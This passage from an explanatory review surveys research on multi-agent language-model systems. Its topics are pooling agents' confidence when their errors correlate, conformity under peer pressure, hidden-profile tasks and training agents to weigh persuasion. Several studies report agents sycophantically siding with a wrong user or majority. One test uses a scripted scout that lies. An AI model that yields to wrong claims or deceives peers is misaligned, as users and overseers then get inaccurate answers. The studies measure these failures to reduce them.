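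The threshold in the second step is a sensible precaution because agents in other experiments became more confident during debate whether or not they had reason to.

Elahi and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Phi, Gemma and Qwen families. They used six pairs for each of five tests: yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ), two tests of whether a writer supports or opposes something (VAST and EZStance), hate speech detection (HatEval) and college-level MMLU questions. The fitted discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 cases, with a median of 0.65. At that value, two agents that give the same answer with 80% confidence have a combined confidence of 86%. It would be 80% if one agent only repeated the other, and 94% if the two were independent.

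The next table shows calibration error (ECE) and Brier scores for the agents' own ratings. "One agent" is the better of the two agents after an ordinary debate, with its confidence recalibrated.

| Test | ECE: one agent | ECE: combined, no discount | ECE: combined, discount | Brier: one agent | Brier: combined, no discount | Brier: combined, discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.012 | 0.085 | 0.055 | 0.169 | 0.138 | 0.133 |
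| VAST | 0.044 | 0.135 | 0.071 | 0.212 | 0.213 | 0.197 |
| EZStance | 0.017 | 0.087 | 0.042 | 0.228 | 0.230 | 0.224 |
| HatEval | 0.047 | 0.088 | 0.043 | 0.246 | 0.241 | 0.234 |
| MMLU | 0.050 | 0.170 | 0.103 | 0.214 | 0.242 | 0.224 |

Combining the confidence of calibrated agents without a discount made calibration worse on every test. The discount undid much of this, but a single recalibrated agent still had a lower calibration error on four of the five tests. However, the combined confidence had a better Brier score on every test except MMLU, because it separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly.

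Elahi and colleagues measured this separation by accepting the most confident answers first and tracking accuracy as they accepted more. By this measure, the combined confidence typically scored a little over two percentage points higher than a debate held only when the agents disagreed. The answers themselves improved less. Their F1, a measure of accuracy, ranged from 0.9 points below that of the better single agent to 3.4 points above it. With ordinary debate, F1 ranged from 8.2 points below to 4.4 points above.

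Most of this benefit may not require debate. When the researchers combined the agents' first answers without debate, the separation was only 0.1 points worse with token probabilities and 0.5 points worse with the agents' own ratings. This supports collecting independent answers first and using confidence to combine them.

### Why the discount leaves the ranking unchanged

In the two worked cases, the agents that agree at 80% have combined log-odds of 2.77, and the agents that disagree at 90% and 70% have 1.35. Multiplying both by a discount of 0.65 gives 1.80 and 0.88, so the probabilities fall from 94% to 86% and from 79% to 71%. The first case is still the more certain one, because multiplying every value by the same positive number never changes which is larger or which answer is chosen.

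The discount therefore can't help a group pick a better answer or identify its most doubtful answers. It matters when a program compares confidence with a fixed cut-off. An orchestrator that accepts any answer with confidence above 90% would accept the first case without the discount and recheck it with the discount.

Using one discount for both agreement and disagreement is a compromise, because shared mistakes make agreement weaker evidence but can make the more confident side of a disagreement more likely to be right. Suppose the agents at 90% and 70% tend to be right on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.3. Compared with independent agents, the cases where only the first is right fall from 27 to about 23 in 100, and those where only the second is right fall from 7 to about 3. When they disagree, the first agent is then right 89% of the time, so the undiscounted 79% was already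 too low and the discount lowers it further. The single discount probably worked in these tests because the agents agreed more often than they disagreed.

### Following uncertainty through the messages

To fit their numbers, Elahi and colleagues need questions with known answers. *UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) doesn't, because it uses only the token probabilities that the agents already produce. Its method starts with the log-probability of each response in the discussion, a negative number that is closer to zero when the agent is more confident.

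Each agent also has a running score. When an agent revises its answer after reading others, the program updates the score:

new score = (1 − v) × old score + v × log-probability of the new response.

The weight v on an agent's new response is larger when the agents it read were more confident than it was, meaning their scores were closer to zero, and smaller when they were less confident. The group's uncertainty is the negative of the average running score across all agents and rounds.

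In one of Li and colleagues' examples, three agents gave the same correct answer to a biology question, with scores of −43, −13 and −13.05. The third agent then read the others' answers and repeated its own at greater length, which lowered its log-probability to −41.02. Because one of the agents it had read was far less confident, v was only 0.29, so the running score fell only to −21.16 and the longer wording was not mistaken for real doubt.

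Li and colleagues tested UMAS with GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout in two systems: a debate among three agents, and DyLAN, which drops weaker agents during the discussion. Averaged over five tests of knowledge, maths, medicine and programming, UMAS separated right from wrong group answers with an AUROC of 0.75 for Llama and 0.74 for GPT-4o mini. The best methods that used only the final output reached 0.63 and 0.65. More than half of this gain came from averaging log-probabilities over the whole discussion, without adjusting for what each agent had read.

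UMAS also helped to choose between repeated runs. When GPT-4o mini agents debated each algebra question five times and the program kept the least uncertain run, accuracy rose from 83.7% to 96.3%. The test compared UMAS with other uncertainty scores. A majority vote over the five runs would also have been a useful comparison.

The UMAS score ranks discussions from more to less certain, but a score of −21 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right. A developer who wants a percentage still has to compare scores with past outcomes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect a mistake that all the agents make confidently. They also acknowledge that it doesn't suit debates with a proposer and a critic, because a critic's confidence means little unless you know what the critic objects to.

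### The same agents with and without communication

*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by checking how the agents would have answered separately. Suppose eight of ten agents agree after a discussion. Their agreement is strong evidence if all eight gave that answer before they talked, but if only three did, the discussion produced most of the agreement.

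Huang and colleagues built 20 agents by combining four models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4) with five prompt styles. The agents answered questions from five tests, either separately or in one of four layouts, which included a debate and a chain in which each agent read all the earlier answers.

Agents that had different models and prompts and answered separately still tended to be right and wrong on the same questions, with an estimated correlation of 0.35. Debating added 0.12 to the correlation, and working in a chain added 0.18. Sharing a base model added 0.10 but explained almost none of the variation between pairs. Sharing a prompt style added less than 0.01, so giving copies of one model different instructions did little to make their mistakes independent.

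However, communication didn't always make the vote share a worse guide to whether the winning answer was right. The share of agents behind the winning answer had an average calibration error of 18.0 points when the agents answered separately and 14.6 after a debate. Agents answering separately often gave different wrong answers, so an answer with half the votes could be right far more than half the time. The chain had the largest error (19.5 points), partly because agents converged on false answers to TruthfulQA questions.

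CAGE-CAL, a method from Huang and colleagues, builds two graphs for each question, one of the agents' separate answers and one of their answers after the exchange. Links between agents record who read whom and how often each pair was right or wrong together on the 20 most similar training questions. A neural network compares the two graphs and estimates the probability that the group's answer is right.

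| Source of the group's confidence | Calibration error (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes for the winning answer | 18.0 | 0.73 |
| Share of votes, recalibrated | 7.0 | 0.73 |
| DiscoUQ-LLM (trained on features of the disagreement) | 7.1 | 0.73 |
| CAGE-CAL | 5.6 | 0.84 |

Recalibrating the vote share removed most of the calibration error without improving discrimination, much as Elahi and colleagues' discount did. CAGE-CAL improved discrimination because it added information about the agents. Which agents tend to fail together seems to have mattered more than how they would have answered alone. Comparing the answers after the exchange with the separate answers, which gives the method its name, contributed little of the gain. The graph of answers after the exchange reached an AUROC of 0.81 by itself, and adding the graph of separate answers raised it by less than 0.01.

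CAGE-CAL also worked on layouts not in its training data, with an AUROC of 0.82 and a calibration error of 6.6 points. The agents and tests stayed the same, so this result doesn't show how well the method would work with new models or a new kind of question.

### Discounts for stronger models

All of the fitted corrections so far come from fairly small open models, and stronger models can share more of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two chatbot replies. On 400 pairs, five small open models were right 66% of the time on average, and their errors correlated at 0.20. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. By the formula above, these three are equivalent to 1.41 independent judges, although they come from different companies.

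These averages show roughly what would happen if a developer reused the small models' discount for stronger models. When two judges agree, the small models' figures imply a discount of 0.83, and the stronger models' figures imply 0.60. Two of the stronger judges that agree are right about 95% of the time. Applying the small models' discount would put their confidence at 98%, which implies fewer than two errors per 100 agreed answers, when there would actually be about five.

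Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent, but it doesn't guarantee a more accurate majority vote. When Hossain and colleagues combined the five small models with six stronger ones, the effective number rose to 3.83, compared with 1.41 for the three strongest. But the mixed group's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs, while the vote of the three strongest was right on 93.3%. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed group did better (71.3% against 68.0%).

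### The need for known answers

A developer can fit a new discount for each group, but this requires questions with known answers. Elahi and colleagues used 195 to 2,354 such questions per test. They used the fewest for MMLU, where the discounted confidence also had its largest calibration error, though confidence may have been harder to calibrate on that test.

The correction is harder to estimate for good agents, because it depends on the mistakes they share, and they share few. At the rates that Hossain and colleagues found, 100 labelled questions would contain only about five on which two of the strongest judges were both wrong. That number could easily be three or seven by chance, so the estimated reliability of their agreement could be anywhere from 93% to 97%.

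With enough data, estimates of shared error carry over to new questions of the same kind. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) analyzed 174,384 votes by 28 language models on four yes-or-no screening tests. Li and Hai estimated how the models' errors overlapped on half of the questions, then used those estimates to predict the losses from committees' mistakes on the other half. Their predictions accounted for 97% of the variation in those losses, compared with 84% for predictions that assumed the models' errors were independent.

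Known answers are more useful for correcting a group's confidence than for improving its choices. Kohli tried established methods of weighting the nine judges, some of which used the right answers, and they closed at most 11% of the gap between the group's accuracy and that of independent judges. Hossain and colleagues used 100 labelled examples to choose between a plain majority vote and three alternatives on each of eight sets of factual questions, and their program chose the plain vote every time.

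### Answers that neither match nor differ

Open-ended questions are a problem for pooling too, because the formulas require a program to tell whether two answers are the same. Suppose one agent blames a fall in sales on a price rise, another blames it on the price rise and a new competitor, and each is 80% confident. If the program treats the answers as the same, the combined confidence is 94% before any discount. If it treats them as different, the log-odds cancel and neither answer gets more than 50%. In this example, whether the program matches the answers affects the result more than any discount in Elahi and colleagues' range.

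Rating each claim separately would show that both agents blame the price rise. But the program would then need a new confidence for every claim and a new estimate of how much the agents' errors overlap on claims of that kind.

UMAS is the easiest of the three methods to apply to open-ended work, because it uses the probabilities of the text and doesn't have to match answers. However, its results on such work are weaker. On programming problems, where correct solutions can look very different, its AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.65. Elahi and colleagues tested only questions with a fixed list of answers, and Huang and colleagues used questions with short answers that a program could compare. None of the three groups tested its method on written reports like those that workers send to an orchestrator.

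## Whether agents can be made sceptical without ignoring a correct dissenter

An agent that distrusts its peers is less likely to give up a right answer when they disagree, but it is also less likely to let them correct a wrong one. If every agent in a group is distrustful, an agent with the right answer can't correct the others. In BenchForm, agents followed wrong majorities in some conditions and went against right ones in another.

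Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, measure the two effects separately. They call the share of right answers that an agent keeps after hearing its peers its "resistance" (R), and the share of wrong answers that it corrects its "utility" (U). If the agent starts out right with probability p, its accuracy afterwards is

pR + (1 − p)U.

Suppose a developer makes an agent more sceptical, so that R, the chance that it stays right if it starts out right, rises from 0.85 to 0.95, and U, the chance that it ends up right if it starts out wrong, falls from 0.40 to 0.20. If the agent starts out right 80% of the time, its accuracy after the discussion rises from 76% to 80%. If it starts out right 20% of the time, its accuracy falls from 49% to 35%. Whether scepticism helps therefore depends on how often the agent is right before the discussion, and the agent usually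 lacks that information.

### A liar among four scouts

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two tests the company ran on its own Claude models, one of misplaced trust and one of neglected evidence.

In the test of misplaced trust, a listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could only learn about from four scripted scouts. Each scout reported on part of the world, such as the speed of a route, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

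Anthropic compared the listener with two simple rules. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" excludes the liar once its reports have contradicted those of two other scouts. Suppose traffic moves at 50 km/h on the north route and 40 km/h on the south. Two honest scouts report 50 for the north route, and the liar reports 10. The average is about 37, so "trust everyone" picks the slower south route. "Learn who lies" excludes the 10 and picks the north route. The rule requires a second contradiction because a single one shows only that one of the two scouts is wrong.

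As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5's routing accuracy stayed near 0.85, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 0.62. Newer models generally scored closer to a listener that detects every lie, and Anthropic found the same ranking of models in four scenarios.

An overconfident peer may be harder to catch than this liar. If it runs on the same model as the other agents, they may make the same mistake and so fail to contradict it. A peer that errs only on hard questions also builds a good record on the easy ones.

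### Facts that only one agent holds

Anthropic's test of neglected evidence used a hidden profile, a task in which the facts every member knows favour a wrong option, while facts scattered among the members show that another option is better. *Consilience* (2026) traces the design to the psychologists Stasser and Titus, who introduced it in 1985 to study how groups pool information.

Four agents discussed a choice between two options, for example in hiring or buying property, and then voted. Groups running on Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups running on other models did so in 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Four agents voting at random would give the better option a majority 31% of the time, so the groups running on other models did roughly as well as chance or worse.

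Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a set of 65 hidden profiles. In one, four agents choose between three places to take refuge. All of them know that West City has hotels with supplies and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these facts rule out the bridge. The remaining two agents each know one fact, about a supply truck and a fire, and these together rule out the tunnel to East Town. The right choice is North Hill, which still has a driveway.

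Li and colleagues tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. Groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Groups running on Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1%. On three of the tasks, human participants were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start.

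To test whether the groups had failed because agents ignored the scattered facts or because they never heard them, Li and colleagues made each agent state everything it knew in its first message. On 18 tasks, groups running on GPT-4.1 then chose correctly 92.6% of the time, and groups running on Gemini 2.5 Flash 98.2%. So these agents usually did use a decisive fact once a peer had mentioned it. Most of the failures came from agents that held such a fact and didn't share it, a problem that making listeners more receptive would not fix.

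### Why one level of trust doesn't suit both cases

Among the scouts, a report that contradicts the others is probably the lie, but in a hidden profile, a fact that only one agent reports may decide the question. Anthropic argues that a general increase in scepticism would help agents resist the liar but make the lone fact easier to dismiss, while a general increase in trust would do the reverse. People adjust their trust to the circumstances, as when courts discount testimony from witnesses with a stake in the outcome but protect a lone witness.

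However, Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can improve on one without getting worse on the other. An agent can also tell the two situations apart, because the liar contradicts what other scouts say about the same road, while the agent that knows about the dam reports something new. An agent could therefore distrust reports that contradict several others and still take new facts seriously. This rule would fail against a false report about something nobody else has seen.

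### Prompts and assigned dissenters

A developer can try to use a prompt to set how much an agent trusts other agents. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), for instance, defines eight levels of agreeableness, from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony ahead of accuracy.

Song and colleagues told agents to think for themselves and judge their peers' answers critically. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, each of which answered questions alongside three to six scripted peers. The agents' average accuracy alongside these peers was 52.4% both with and without the prompt. Wynn and colleagues' prompt, which promised a payoff for correct answers, had also failed to prevent harmful flips.

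Hao and colleagues tried to make agents less likely to adopt their peers' answers. Their intervention did not depend on which answer was right. It reduced changes from right answers to wrong ones as well as changes from wrong answers to right ones, and they detected no gain in accuracy.

Prompts to disagree helped even less on hidden-profile tasks. On three of Li and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4.1 agents' accuracy was 23.3% after an ordinary discussion and 1.7% when they were prompted to be "conflictual". With an even more combative prompt, individual agents were right 25.8% of the time, but no group had a majority for the right option. Telling agents that others might have different information raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. A single agent with all the facts was right 73.3% of the time.

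Another remedy is to assign one agent to object. With one such dissenter among four agents, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2% for GPT-4.1 and from 0% to 27.8% for GPT-5-mini. It barely changed for GPT-4.1-mini and fell from 88.9% to 30.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because the dissenter objects regardless of the evidence, its objections give the others no information about which option is better. They can help only by delaying agreement until an agent mentions a missing fact, and they can spoil a discussion that was already going well.

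Li and colleagues got more consistent results by changing what they required agents to say. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and what remained uncertain before voting. The table shows percentage accuracy on 18 tasks.

| Model | Ordinary discussion | Structured exchange |
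|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.3 | 74.3 |

The gains may be smaller than they look. On larger sets of these tasks, ordinary discussion got groups running on GPT-4.1 to 32% and groups running on Gemini 2.5 Flash to 55%, far above the starting figures here. Li and colleagues also used only true facts and did not test the format with a liar in the group. A format that brings out every agent's facts would bring out a liar's false claims too.

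### Labels for agents that give in too easily

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do better when they know how sycophantic each of their peers is. Six Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters discussed exam questions. For each question, a user named a wrong answer, and each agent replied "correct" or "incorrect". The agents then saw each other's replies and could change their own over several rounds.

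The researchers first measured how often each model, on its own, sided with a wrong user after giving a different answer to a neutral version of the question. They used these rates to label the models from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic" and showed the labels to the agents during the discussion.

The labels raised the accuracy of the final majority by 10.5 percentage points. Llama 3B, the model that improved most, gained 22 points. Most models switched to the user's wrong answer less often, and some switched to the right answer more often. On a poster about the same work, Kasprova and colleagues report that the group's sycophancy after discussion fell by 8.8 points.

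However, the user was always wrong, so a group that rejected every claim would have scored 100%. The prompt also explained the labels by referring to "the user's incorrect stance" in past cases, which may have hinted at the right reply. Random labels also reduced sycophancy, though generally by less. Without trials in which the user was right, the experiment can't show whether the labels made agents better at choosing whom to believe or just more likely to say "incorrect".

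One practical advantage of the labels is that measuring sycophancy requires a user's claim that is known to be wrong, but not the right answer. But the resulting label is a weak measure of skill, because a model that contradicts every user would count as the least sycophantic, however often it was wrong.

### Private answers before the exchange

Agents can't copy an answer they haven't seen. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) applies this idea to agents that decide together what to admit to a shared knowledge base. Each agent commits to a vote in private before the system reveals any votes. In one of the paper's tests, removing private voting lowered precision, the share of accepted entries that deserved acceptance, from 82.6% to 74.4%. Removing the extra weight for agents with good voting records lowered it only to 79.4%.

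Precision reflects the bad entries a group accepts but not the good ones it rejects, so these figures cover only half of the dilemma. Private voting keeps a dissenter from changing its position under pressure, but the other agents can still outvote it three to one.

Private votes would be almost useless for a hidden profile. On Li and colleagues' three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents were right only 0.8% of the time before they talked, so there was hardly any correct dissent to protect. The agents would need to write down their facts as well as their choices before the exchange.

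### Training agents to resist and to accept

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, compared training a model only to resist wrong answers with training it to accept right ones as well. They had two models debate trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. A reply scored a point if its answer was right, plus a point for each right answer that followed from it later in the conversation. Training then taught a model to prefer the higher-scoring reply. The balanced version learned equally from cases where it should resist a wrong answer and cases where it should accept a right one.

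The table shows how often each model kept a right answer when a peer argued for a wrong one, and how often it corrected a wrong answer when a peer argued for the right one. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Kept: untrained | Kept: resist-only | Kept: balanced | Corrected: untrained | Corrected: resist-only | Corrected: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.3 | 64.7 | 53.0 | 65.6 | 22.4 | 59.2 |
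| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1 | 54.7 | 61.7 | 59.2 | 19.4 | 60.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.5 | 50.7 | 80.4 | 61.5 | 13.7 | 68.7 |

Resist-only training made the two smaller models much better at keeping right answers, but all three models lost most of their ability to accept a correction. Balanced training improved both abilities in the Llama models. Mistral kept twice as many right answers as before, but its rate of accepting corrections fell by about six points. These results are the clearest support for the idea that an agent can become more sceptical without ignoring a correct peer.

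Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that the probabilities the balanced Llama-3.1-8B gave to its own answer and to the peer's answer correctly predicted, in about 96% of cases, whether it would switch. How confident the messages sounded made no significant difference. Relying on these probabilities is a good defence against a confident tone, but only when the agent already has some idea of the answer. In a hidden profile, the right option looks implausible to every agent at the start, so an agent that judges by plausibility could still dismiss it.

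Song and colleagues' training results were less encouraging. Fine-tuning small models on correct answers lowered their resistance by about 16 points and raised their utility by about seven. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, did better. In its best version, average accuracy among peers rose from 52.4% to 60.7%. But accuracy without peers rose about as much, from 57.1% to 65.6%. The models had become better at answering the questions, but the presence of peers still lowered their accuracy by about five points.

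Putting less emphasis on politeness in training is unlikely to be enough to stop agents from conforming. Kumarappan and Mujoo found in *Not Just RLHF* that models already yield to a consensus of peers before developers train them to be helpful assistants, and that this training partly reduces the problem.

### Judging the source or checking the claim

A listener that trusts a peer less discounts everything the peer says, including its correct objections. Suppose the two disagree on 100 questions, and the listener is right on 60 of them and the peer on the other 40. If the listener switches to the peer's answer half the time, it makes 30 harmful switches and 20 useful ones. A warning label that halves how often it switches leaves 15 harmful switches and 10 useful ones.

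Suppose instead that the listener ignores the label and runs a check that passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If it switches whenever the peer's answer passes, it makes 12 harmful flips and 36 useful ones. The check does better than the label because it can accept one claim from a peer and reject another from the same peer.

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on both approaches in *Epistemic Context Learning*. They trained 3-billion-parameter models to answer maths and coding questions after reading responses from two peers, one that had always been right over five earlier rounds and one that had always been wrong. The peers continued as before in the ordinary test, swapped roles in a second test, and were both wrong in a third. The table shows accuracy in per cent for models that saw only the peers' answers and for models that also saw the peers' reasoning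 on the current question.

| Questions and model | Trained without peers | Answers: usual | Answers: swapped | Answers: both wrong | Reasoning: usual | Reasoning: swapped | Reasoning: both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-3B | 64.9 | 73.0 | 62.2 | 5.4 | 86.5 | 81.1 | 48.7 |
| Maths, Llama-3.2-3B | 37.8 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 32.4 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5 | 75.7 | 67.6 | 12.2 | 86.5 | 89.2 | 32.4 |
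| Code, Llama-3.2-3B | 43.2 | 59.5 | 51.4 | 5.4 | 83.8 | 85.1 | 20.3 |

Models that saw the reasoning did almost as well when the peers swapped roles, so they had learned to judge the messages and mostly ignored the peers' records. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a weakness, because a record can help when a model can't judge the reasoning itself. But it is an advantage for a correct dissenter with a bad record, because the models still consider the dissenter's reasoning.

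Reasoning also helped when both peers were wrong, although accuracy was still lower than for models trained without peers. The percentages are consistent with tests of only 74 questions, so the small differences could be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues split the task in two to make models use the history. The model first reads only the history and writes a profile of each peer. It then answers the new question with the profiles in place of the history. Even without training, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on code from 50.0% to 75.7% when it saw only answers. But one peer in this test was always right, so a model could score 100% by identifying that peer and copying it. As a model gets better at this, its accuracy should fall more when the reliable peer makes a mistake.

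Agents can also use a disagreement as a reason to check, without first deciding whom to believe. When Hao and colleagues' agents individually reconsidered the questions they had disagreed on, the group corrected 130 of its answers but made 75 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point, and token use rose by 28%. The gain is small, probably in part because a model that rechecks its own answer often repeats its mistake.

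A check by a separate agent can avoid some of that attachment. When Anthropic set 45 agents to search software for vulnerabilities, the agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter decided whether each finding was new and valid. With Mythos Preview, the system found 266 vulnerabilities. Anthropic doesn't report how many valid findings the arbiter rejected, so the result doesn't show how well the system handles a correct agent whose reviewers doubt it.

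The right kind of check depends on why the agents disagree. Running a program can show whether it works, whoever wrote it. Solving a maths problem again may reveal a mistake, but an agent can't learn by reasoning alone that a dam is about to release water. If only one agent has seen a fact, a citation is more useful, because the others can read the dam operator's warning for themselves. They still have to decide whether the warning is genuine and up to date. Checking everything can take a lot of work, and orchestrators that recheck doubtful reports sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones.
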